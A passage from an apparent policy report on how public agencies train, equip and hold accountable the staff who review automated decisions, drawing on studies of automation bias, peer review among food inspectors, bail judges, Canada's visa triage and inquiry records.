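| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 28 | 28 |
| False overrides | 11 | 27 |
| Expected per 1,000 files: errors corrected | 56 | 56 |
| Expected per 1,000 files: right outputs spoiled | 18 | 45 |
| Cautious estimate: errors corrected | 44 | 44 |
| Cautious estimate: right outputs spoiled | 33 | 65 |

The cautious estimate allows for chance in the sample by using the low end of the plausible range for errors caught and the high end for false overrides. C does more good than harm even on that estimate, so the agency can let her override alone. D probably helps a little but might be doing harm, so the agency should keep having a colleague check D's overrides and give D more practice with correct outputs that look wrong.

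The agency should also set a minimum for errors caught, or a trainee who never overrode anything would pass. It can test the remaining skills by having a colleague read a sample of the trainee's written reasons, and by planting the same fault in six files to see whether she reports the pattern.

### What training can do

Agencies have little research to guide how they train reviewers. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed ways of improving frontline decisions and found "virtually no systematic evidence" on training that officials receive before they start work. Training for people already in the job has a somewhat better record. In a randomised trial in India, crime victims became more satisfied with the police after officers took courses lasting a few days. Courses for practising doctors had small benefits, and worked best when they were interactive, lasted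 longer and taught small groups from one specialty. Courses for teachers often made no difference to their pupils' results.

Psychologists have tested training for people who use automated aids, mostly in simulations and some time ago. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues reported that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the aid had not flagged. In a small experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. This supports having reviewers practise on wrong outputs instead of only warning them, but more thorough checking does not necessarily catch more errors, and a simulated plant is very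 different from a benefits office.

Newer studies compare people with different backgrounds, which is weaker evidence about training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, with members of the public. The cadets changed their answers less often after seeing advice, and responded more to information about its error rate and how thoroughly it had been tested. Their training may be the reason, but the study did not test this, and people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

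Knowing the subject only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong outputs. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online used an AI system's suggestions to make decisions about teaching. When they saw only the system's label and that label was wrong, the tutors made the wrong decision 66 percent of the time and the online participants about 76 percent. When the system gave written reasoning without highlighting passages, the tutors had no significant advantage. A benefits agency therefore can't assume that an experienced caseworker will recognize a wrong output, especially if it comes with a plausible explanation.

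Another technique is calibration feedback, which shows people how well their confidence matches their results. A reviewer might learn that she got only 14 of 20 decisions right when she had felt 90 percent sure of each. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier research in which asking people to reflect on their own confidence helped them decide when to rely on an AI system. The training plan could include this with little extra work by recording a confidence rating for each practice case.

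Feedback seems to help more when people get it often, according to a healthcare analysis that Ho and Sherman describe. The evidence on ranking people is mixed, and in one trial, ranking trainee health workers lowered their exam scores. Trainers would probably do better to show reviewers their own mistakes privately than to publish rankings.

### Food inspectors who compared their judgements

The best evidence on making officials more consistent comes from restaurant inspections, which involved no algorithm. Inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, apply a health code based on a federal model of nearly 800 pages. Even so, two inspectors who watched the same restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs disagreed over whether it was a violation.

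In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) reports a randomised trial in which half the county's inspectors reviewed each other's work. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. One led the inspection, both scored it separately, and they then discussed their differences. The group also met weekly to work through the parts of the code that caused the most disagreement, and the county wrote guidance on them.

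The paired inspectors disagreed in 60 percent of inspections, although they were looking at the same kitchen. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors from the two halves of the staff carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations found by 17 to 19 percent and appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors. Ho attributes the increase to inspectors who had previously been reluctant to record violations.

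Inspectors also learned practical skills from each other. One with 18 years' experience routinely asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks clean can be dirty inside. Someone who had only read the code might not think to do that. A benefits reviewer might similarly learn from a colleague which employers' pay records to distrust.

The trial is a limited guide to reviewing automated decisions. Recording more violations is an improvement only if the violations were real, and nobody had a perfect record of the violations in every kitchen to check them against. The programme also combined joint visits, discussion and new guidance, so the results do not show which part mattered. Inspectors who agree may also all be making the same mistake, as the Robodebt staff did.

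The county extended the programme to all its food inspectors, who now take part every month or two. But *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that substantial differences between inspectors remained. The county later made restaurants display ratings, which gave inspectors a new reason to be lenient. Despite the programme, they began to record fewer serious violations, although independent observers saw no matching improvement in the kitchens.

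A benefits agency could copy the method without sending anyone out in pairs. Two reviewers would decide the same ten files separately each month, compare their answers and pass the disagreements to whoever writes the guidance. If each file took 12 minutes and the discussion took an hour, this would take each reviewer three hours a month.

Review by a separate quality team has done less well. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits. Staff lawyers checked a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Across nearly 600,000 cases between 2003 and 2016, these reviews made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or a higher court sent a decision back. The researchers blame the board's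 use of the programme to measure its own accuracy, because meeting that measure conflicted with correcting errors. An agency that planted errors to train its reviewers could create the same conflict if it also used the results to tell ministers how well review was working.

### Recommendation, score or evidence

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two ways designers try to stop people from following wrong outputs. One is to encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other is to help them understand how the system works and how reliable it is. If the system proposes refusing a benefit, the first approach might show the reviewer a payslip and the relevant rule, while the second might show a 78 percent confidence rating with an explanation.

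Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared ten kinds of display by asking people recruited online, not officials, to judge whether sentences written by an AI system were factually accurate. A second AI system searched the web and judged the same sentences. It was right 87.7 percent of the time overall, but only 60.5 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where it had the least confidence. On those sentences, people did better without any help, and their majority answer was right 71.3 percent of the time.

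On this difficult set, showing people only the search results and relevant quotations helped when the system was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Adding the system's verdict and confidence led people to rely on the system too much. The best arrangement let the system decide the sentences on which its confidence was high and gave the rest to people who saw only the evidence. This arrangement got 91.3 percent right, compared with 89.3 percent for people working without help.

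As participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that steered them towards an answer began to make their judgements worse. An agency that tests a screen on new reviewers should test it again a few months later, since experienced reviewers may need a different one.

Showing people two possible answers is another way to stop them from accepting the only one they are given. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with people recruited online to answer difficult questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Each person saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 percent.

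But most of the gain came from people adopting correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Showing two candidate answers would therefore be a weak safeguard when a reviewer's main job is to catch errors. Reviewers might also assume that one of the two must be right, when a benefits claim may call for a third answer, such as a smaller award.

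An agency can also choose when reviewers see the system's output. The mock criminal cases described earlier gave some support to asking people for their own judgement first, but people who judge first can still be swayed by a wrong suggestion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants, who were not officials either, made a choice before seeing the system's suggestion. They switched 48 percent of the time when the system was right and 34 percent of the time when it was wrong.

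These experiments support showing reviewers the evidence before the system's recommendation, at least when the system has low confidence. They do not settle what a benefits office should do, because the participants had no caseload, legal duties or claimant to telephone. Evidence also takes time to read. An agency could test this by giving a random half of its reviewers the documents first and the recommendation only after they had recorded a view, then comparing how many planted errors each half caught and how long they took.

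### A recommendation with its sources

When a task is mostly searching a long file for facts, a recommendation can help if it takes the reviewer straight to the relevant page. For example, when someone does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, an American court can rule for the creditor without a trial, in what is called a default judgment. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments each year. They have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages.

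Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that had bought the debt. In 4 percent, a major defect, such as the company suing too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have awarded less, and 32 percent contained errors that needed correcting before judgment.

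The researchers then built an assistant using a language model. It marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a reason and quotes the passage it relied on, which the user can open in the original file. The researchers tested it on 66 law students, not court staff. All the students had 80 minutes of training, including practice reviews of acceptable and unacceptable cases. They were then randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

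Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. They gained most where they had to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. Their accuracy on that requirement rose from 78 to 88 percent. The assistant also helped them find judgments in which the amount requested was too high. They caught 17 of 18 such defects with it and 11 without it.

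Students using the assistant sometimes followed its wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88 percent for students alone, 93 percent for the assistant alone and 94 percent for the two together. The assistant clearly helped the students, but the evidence that the students improved on the assistant is much weaker because that difference was not statistically significant.

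Court staff might benefit more than the students did because they know the work better. They might also benefit less, because they have less than half the time, and a hurried reviewer may accept a recommendation without opening the source. The training cannot explain the students' improvement, because both groups of students received it.

Quotations let a reviewer see at once when the assistant has misread a date, but they don't show when it has overlooked a page, a problem with any summary. A court that adopted such an assistant could have staff read a few files in full each week to look for what the quotations left out.

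### Canada's visa officers, who do not see the analysis

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has gone further than hiding a score. Its software sorts every visitor visa application from outside Canada, approving some routine applicants as eligible and sending the other applications to officers according to their complexity. IRCC (2022) says that the software never recommends refusal and that only an officer can refuse an application.

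*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's published assessment of the system, which states that officers will not know the rules the software uses to sort or approve applications and will not receive its analysis. Officers therefore cannot defer to a score or explanation, and a refusal should reflect their own reading of the file. This also makes their decisions more useful as an independent check on the software.

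The drawback is that officers can't easily find the system's faults. An officer who does not know the rules cannot notice that one of them sends a whole group of simple applications to the slow queue. Even an officer who approves every application from such a group may not realise that software caused the delay. The benefits reviewer in the training plan is in almost the opposite position, since she learns how the software works in order to find its mistakes.

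Officers may also infer more than the department intends. An officer who receives only complex applications can guess that the software did not find them routine, much as the Dutch childcare officials came to treat selection as a sign of fraud. IRCC says in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for a similar work permit tool that it trains officers not to let the sorting influence their decisions. Mixing some routine applications into the complex queue would be a more reliable protection. The DWP already mixes randomly chosen requests with the ones its model flags.

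Automatic approvals carry a different risk. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, on grounds such as security, and may reopen the question of eligibility if something looks wrong. But the software has already approved eligibility, and the officer isn't shown how it reached that result, which makes a mistake harder to find. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes a safeguard in which officers fully review a share of the applications that the software has picked for approval.

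The department's approach to suspected fraud fits the experiments on displays better. When software finds a risk pattern, staff may ask a university or bank whether a document is genuine. According to a 2023 government statement on openparliament.ca, officers see only the result of that check, not the pattern. This gives them a fact to weigh without a warning that might bias how they read the rest of the file.

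A screen can influence an officer even when it shows no recommendation. The department also uses Chinook, a tool that gathers information from applications into a spreadsheet without recommending a decision. Das and colleagues report that immigration lawyers worried about officers relying on this condensed version and sending generic refusals. An officer who reads only the spreadsheet could miss a letter explaining an applicant's unusual bank balance.

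It is reasonable to hide the analysis from the officer who makes the first decision. The department also needs people who know the rules and look for faults across many cases. They could check, for example, whether officers approve nearly everyone in some part of the complex queue, which would suggest that the software was delaying those people needlessly. Officers could also see the analysis for a sample of their finished cases and comment on it. This would gradually teach them the rules and make them somewhat less independent, so the department might ask only officers who are about to move to other work.

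### Keeping skills that reviewers seldom use

A reviewer can judge an output well only if she could have decided the case herself. Much of that ability comes from deciding cases, which is the work that automation removes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industry, where automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle its failures with less practice than they had before.

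Recent research on AI often mentions the danger of deskilling but less often measures it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, lists professional deskilling among the concerns about relying on language models. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

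The loss may take years to show in a benefits office. The nurses in Arkansas had set hours of care before the formula was introduced, but a nurse who joined ten years later would have known only the questionnaire. Override rates alone would not show this difference.

An agency can slow this loss by having reviewers decide some cases without seeing the output. A caseworker with 1,000 files a year might do this for 50 of them, which would take about 33 hours at 40 minutes each. The agency could use the same decisions as a blind check on the software and on colleagues who had reviewed the output. It could also repeat part of the entry test every year and compare each group's results with its earlier ones.

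Recruits probably need more than the 15 unaided cases in the training plan. An agency could have them decide ordinary claims by hand for their first few months, under supervision, before they review any outputs. This is expensive, since the software could do the work in seconds. But if the agency has to suspend a faulty system, it will need people who can decide claims without it.

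## Holding reviewers and their agencies to account

A well-trained reviewer who has the right documents may still accept a doubtful output because she expects to get into more trouble for changing it. Agencies create that expectation through audits, appraisals and inquiries, often without meaning to.

### How blame moves the threshold

Suppose a reviewer cares only about avoiding blame and thinks there is a chance *p* that an output is wrong. If she accepts it and it is wrong, she receives blame *A*. If she overrides it and it was right, she receives blame *B*. She will override only if

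*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

which means that *p* has to exceed *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*). If both mistakes bring equal blame, she overrides whenever the output is more likely to be wrong than right. If a false override brings four times as much blame as a miss, she overrides only when she is more than 80 percent sure that the output is wrong.

The agency's own threshold depends on harm instead of blame. It was 25 percent in the earlier example, where a wrongful refusal was three times as bad as a wrongful payment. The reviewer who waits until she is 80 percent sure will uphold many refusals the agency would want reversed. If 100 refusals each had an even chance of being wrong, she would uphold them all, including 50 wrongful ones, which the agency considers as harmful as 150 wrongful payments. Reversing all 100 would cause only 50 wrongful payments.

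A manager can cause this problem even while treating every known mistake alike. Suppose auditors discover half of all wrongful payments, only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, and the manager gives the same reprimand for every mistake that comes to light. A reviewer can then expect five times as much blame for a wrongful payment as for a wrongful refusal, so she needs to be about 83 percent sure that a refusal is wrong before she reverses it. Paperwork also raises the threshold. If either kind of mistake brings her 10 units of blame, and the effort of an override is as unwelcome to her as 2 units of blame, she needs to be 60 percent sure instead of 50.

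Blame can also make officials override too readily. A probation officer who needlessly raises someone's risk level will seldom hear about it, but one who leaves a dangerous person at a low level may have to explain a serious crime. If the second mistake brings nine times as much blame, an officer who cares only about avoiding blame will raise the level whenever there is more than a 10 percent chance that the tool has set it too low. Few officials think only about blame, so this calculation shows the direction in which blame pushes them, not exactly what they will do. It fits the federal probation records, in which about 99 percent of overrides raised the level, although officers may simply have believed that these people were dangerous.

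### Judges with political cover

A change to Kentucky's bail rules helps separate the effects of blame and information. Court staff telephoned judges soon after an arrest and could tell them whether a checklist rated the defendant a low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law started recommending that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about who was dangerous. If judges had treated the recommendation purely as a prediction, it should not have changed their decisions.

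Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, as a comparison group. Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 50 percent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the rise may have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them, which they had previously done in only about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges would have recognised as low-risk without a checklist.

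Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the trouble judges face for visible mistakes, such as releasing someone who then commits a crime. Suppose requiring money bail causes a judge 1 unit of trouble on average and a release that ends in a new arrest causes 10. The judge will require money when the chance of an arrest is above 10 percent. If being able to point to the legislature's recommendation reduces the trouble from a bad release to 5 units, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and more people go home without paying.

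The results are consistent with this account, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have become more lenient because the legislature had told them what it wanted, which officials often treat as a reason in itself. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Similarly, if a benefits agency replaced a score with a recommendation and its reviewers began to accept more outputs, it would not know whether they found the recommendation persuasive or just safer to follow.

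A recommendation to detain can have the opposite effect, because a judge who rejects it cannot use it as a defence if the release goes wrong. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who faced this kind of pressure from voters in competitive partisan elections. It covers 38,953 hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. Judges normally released about two-thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

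Just before the election, the judges who were standing became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 17 judges faced election, in a single round. But what judges knew about defendants cannot easily explain the timing, because an approaching election does not change the risk that defendants pose.

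### When managers can see who follows the system

Reviewers may also worry about seeming unable to think for themselves. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers to identify what was in 50 blurred pictures. Each worker chose an answer, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it if the two differed. The workers knew that the system was right 85 percent of the time. They also knew that a personnel specialist would assess them for a second job at double the pay, looking for people likely to do the same task accurately with the same system.

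For a randomly chosen group of workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the system's answer. Workers whose reliance was hidden switched in 30.5 percent of cases and got 79.1 percent of answers right, while those whose reliance was visible switched in 26.2 percent and got 76.4 percent right. The second group gave up some correct advice and was no better at choosing when to switch.

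Telling some workers that the specialist knew about their good records on the platform did not remove the effect. When Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked people down for relying on the system, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate partners. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people used the system's advice 9 percent less when their reliance on it was visible, even though being seen to rely on it had no financial consequences.

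Labelling pictures is very different from deciding benefit claims, and the system in this task was more accurate than most workers. Making reviewers' reliance on the system visible might help where they accept too many wrong outputs. But a supervisor who treats frequent agreement with an accurate system as laziness gives reviewers a reason to override correct outputs.

### Answering for results or for the way of deciding

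An agency can hold a reviewer to account for whether her decisions were right or for how she reached them. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews research on both. Under outcome accountability, an auditor would recalculate a claimant's income and credit the reviewer if her decision matched. Under process accountability, the auditor would check whether she opened the employer's letter, compared it with the tax record and applied the right rule.

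Outcome accountability rewards accuracy, including accuracy that comes from luck. It also gives people a reason to look for methods better than the official ones. Process accountability rewards careful work even when the result is bad, but it equally rewards following a procedure that does not work. Patil and colleagues warn that it can become a ritual in which staff excuse poor results by saying they followed accepted practice. A Robodebt official who averaged the income exactly as instructed would have passed a process audit based on those instructions.

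A single bad outcome is a poor basis for blaming an official, because it may be due to chance. Suppose a judge releases 20 defendants, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of missing court or facing a new arrest. Even if the judge has assessed every risk perfectly, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one defendant will do so. A court that disciplined judges for one bad result would punish nearly all of them and lead the rest to detain more people. It would do better to examine the reasoning in individual cases and use results to assess performance over hundreds of cases.

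Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which it led people to search for more information, judge probabilities more accurately and give up failing projects sooner. But participants usually did not know which procedure the evaluator preferred, so they had to prepare to defend almost any aspect of their decision, whereas staff in an office with a checklist know exactly what they will have to defend. Participants who answered for their process also often discussed their reasoning in an interview, while those who answered for results might only receive a bonus, so part of the benefit may have come from being treated with respect.

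The effect of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found in three experiments that process accountability improved judgement when people could weigh each fact separately, but had no such advantage when the meaning of one fact depended on the others. Adding up a claimant's sources of income is closer to the first kind of task. Deciding whether two people live together as a couple is closer to the second, because the meaning of a shared address can depend on their finances and family ties.

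Outcome accountability did better in a longer study. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. People who answered for their accuracy (outcome accountability) made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. But the process group shared more useful knowledge with other forecasters. People who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared more useful knowledge than the outcome group.

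A benefits agency could use the same combination by scoring reviewers on planted cases and reading a sample of their reasons. The forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right, so the result is less relevant to decisions whose outcomes nobody sees, such as detaining a defendant.

The early evidence on automated systems comes from a laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Holding them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Because the effect depended on what people were accountable for, an agency that holds reviewers to account mainly for closing cases should not expect the same benefit.

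In *Automation bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots with airline-style cockpit automation, and telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable, though, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel that way and to check. Still, an extra accountability form may add little for officials who already take their responsibility seriously, and may not make others feel accountable.

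Research on other kinds of judgement gives similar reasons for caution. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither of the two kinds of accountability it tested reduced a bias in how people judge others' character. A chapter on intelligence analysts in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) called accountability "no panacea" and recommended controlled field trials of new schemes.

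### The person nearest the failure

Agencies can also hold reviewers to account for failures the reviewers could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Holding the nearest human operator responsible, however, protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

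One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident.

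A caseworker can end up in the same position. With the heaviest caseload in the earlier workload example, she would miss 80 percent of the errors. After a child dies or a family loses its home, an inquiry may find her name beside the approval and conclude that she failed to check properly. That would be true, but it would leave out the manager who set her caseload.

Elish does not think every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed its software instead of the technicians. The accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not see the fault on their screens. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the failure is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it. This may be why a caseworker has more to fear from a single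 tragedy in child protection than from a mass error that emerges slowly, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the cabinet resigned. Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not establish who is legally liable.

The obvious reply is that someone who bears no responsibility has less reason to check. People tend to feel less responsible when they share a task, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a paper on automated hiring, notes that this also happens when they share the task with a machine. A reviewer who knew that the software's supplier would be held responsible for every mistake might stop opening the documents.

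A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how a human supervisor and the company employing her can both be at fault. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her, and the company's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver had been looking down, and investigators asked whether she was watching something on her phone. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. If she was watching a programme, she neglected her job, however badly the company had designed it. But her neglect would not excuse the company for relying on a bored person to take over in an instant.

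Responsibility is therefore not a fixed amount to be divided, and holding an agency fully to account need not excuse a reviewer. It is fair to hold her responsible only for what she could know and change, which Sterz and colleagues' four conditions help to establish. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that similar factors affect how responsible people feel. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. A reviewer whose manager reverses every override is unlikely to feel responsible, even if she is told that she is.

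### Building distrust into the office

Democracies deal with doubts about politicians' competence and motives through elections, courts and divided powers. People can trust the system because it does not require them to trust any one office-holder. Johann Laux, the legal scholar whose ideas the EDPS draws on, applies the same reasoning to reviewers and derives six principles for human oversight. The principles apply both to people who influence a decision before it takes effect, such as a benefits reviewer, and to people who check it later, such as an auditor or appeals officer.

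The principle of justification requires the agency to give reasons for using the software and for believing that its reviewers can supervise it. For the benefits reviewer, the agency would have to test how many wrong refusals people like her catch in the time they have, and publish the results. Transparency requires the agency to tell claimants whether a person really considered their case and to explain the test results in plain language. Laux notes that people trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, which tempts organisations to exaggerate the human's role.

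Collective decisions protect against one person's bad motives and may correct individual mistakes. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements, and suggests adding a third. If three reviewers each decide correctly 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. But three full checks take 36 minutes instead of 12, so the agency would have to reserve them for decisions such as stopping someone's only income. Groups can also amplify an error, particularly if the most senior person speaks first.

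Laux applies periodic mandates and limited competence only to the people who check decisions afterwards. Under a periodic mandate, the benefits office's auditor would change every few years, so that auditors do not soften their findings to win repeat work or out of friendship with the manager. The reviewer could stay in her post and keep learning.

Limited competence here means limited authority. The official who hears an appeal against the reviewer's decision should not work for a manager whose budget depends on refusals. Having another body with enough technical knowledge to challenge the auditor also helps, since other institutions may otherwise defer to the auditor as the only one that understands the system.

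The principle of justiciability and accountability lets claimants contest a decision and the oversight behind it. A refused claimant could hardly argue that the review was inadequate without knowing what the reviewer considered. Laux also raises the possibility of making people personally liable if they fail through intent or negligence, as doctors can be for malpractice. An agency should be wary of this for benefits reviewers. If it made them liable for wrongful payments but not for wrongful refusals, *B* would rise while *A* stayed the same, and they would reverse fewer refusals.

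### Who should answer for what

Suppose the software wrongly refuses a claimant because it counts back pay as income for March. An employer's letter in the file explains the payment, but the reviewer approves the refusal. Several people may have contributed to the mistake, and each should answer for their own part.

A reviewer should be accountable for reading the evidence she had time to read, giving an honest reason for her decision and reporting a fault she sees repeatedly. She should not be accountable for a letter that nobody had scanned or a software flaw she could not see. If she noticed that the letter was missing and kept quiet to meet a target, she shares the blame with whoever set the target.

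The reviewer's supervisor is responsible for the conditions of the review. That includes giving her a manageable number of files, protecting her when a well-reasoned override turns out to be wrong, and passing on her reports. A supervisor who signs an override also takes responsibility for the evidence behind it, and so should read the letter itself before signing, not just the reviewer's account of it.

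Because the agency chose the system, it has to answer for whether the system and the reviewers work well together. Elish describes how regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it hands control to the pilot in the specified time, although people handle such sudden handovers badly. A benefits agency makes a similar mistake if it tests the software and trains the reviewer but never measures how many errors remain after review. Senior managers should also answer for how the agency handled earlier warnings. Once three reviewers have reported the back-pay fault, each further refusal it causes is mainly the agency's failure, even if a fourth reviewer might have caught the error.

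The supplier knows things that the agency does not, such as where the software performed badly in testing and what changed in the latest version. Its contract should require it to disclose known faults, warn the agency before updates and keep old versions so that an investigator can rerun a disputed case. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how AI providers tend to disclaim responsibility for the harm their products do and leave it to the human in the loop. In its example, a chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine and the nurse gets the blame for not catching it. A clause such as "users must verify all outputs" can shift blame to a caseworker in the same way, because it makes her responsible for checking without giving her time to do it. An agency that signs such a clause should pay for the checking it promises. The agency also remains answerable to the claimant, who did not choose the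 supplier.

### A record that an inquiry could use

An inquiry can divide responsibility fairly only if it can reconstruct what each person knew and could do. Court data often do not allow this. In Kentucky, for example, the records do not show what information the judge and the court officer discussed. A log of only the system's output and the final decision would also leave out what an inquiry needs.

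The table sets out a fuller record for a case in which the reviewer did notice the employer's letter. The details are invented.

| Entry | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software and data | Version 4.2; March earnings of 2,400 euros, from tax records | Did the fault lie in the data or the calculation? |
| Output | Refuse, income above limit; displayed at 10:14 | What did the reviewer see, and when? |
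| Evidence | Employer's letter, scanned the day before; opened at 10:16 | Could she have known about the error? |
| Decision and reason | Grant; 900 euros was back pay for January and February, according to the letter | Was her reason sound? |
| Authority | Supervisor's approval required | Was she free to change the result? |
| Workload | 30 files that day | Did she have time to check? |
| Approval | Supervisor opened the letter and agreed | Was there a real second check? |
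| Follow-up | Fault reported that day; agency replied six weeks later | Did the agency act on the warning? |

Software can fill in almost all of this automatically, so the reviewer has to type only her reason. The automatic entries should also cover accepted outputs, because those include the errors that reviewers missed. The agency should store the record as it stood at the time of the decision and add later information with a new date. Otherwise an investigator might think the reviewer ignored a document that arrived a week later.

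Suppose two reviewers each approved a wrongful refusal. The record shows that one had 30 files that day and never opened the employer's letter, though it was available on screen. The other had 180 files, and the letter reached the system two days after the decision. An investigator who saw only the final decisions would treat the two reviewers alike. The full record would let the investigator ask the first reviewer why the letter went unopened, and direct most questions about the second case to the people who set the workload and ran the scanning room.

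Hindsight can distort how an investigator reads even a good record, because someone who knows that a family lost its home will easily spot the warning signs. The inquiry could mix the file with nine similar ones and ask experienced officials to decide them all in the time the reviewer had, without telling them which decision went wrong. If most of the officials also approve the refusal, carelessness probably doesn't explain the reviewer's decision.

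Supervisors can also use a record this detailed for surveillance. If they rank staff by how long they keep documents open, staff will open documents and leave them on screen. Almog's freelancers changed their answers just because an evaluator could see how often they followed the system, so reviewers would probably react to closer monitoring too. An agency could reduce this pressure by letting auditors and inquiries see the complete record of a case while giving supervisors only results from planted cases and checked overrides. The reviewer should be able to see her own record and correct it with a dated note, and the claimant should receive the parts that explain the decision.

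## What the law requires of human review

Legislatures and courts have divided responsibility for wrongful refusals differently, and most of their rules bind agencies and suppliers rather than the reviewer. Some of these laws treat an official's involvement as a protection in itself, while others require the agency to make sure the official can do the job.

### Decisions made by a machine alone

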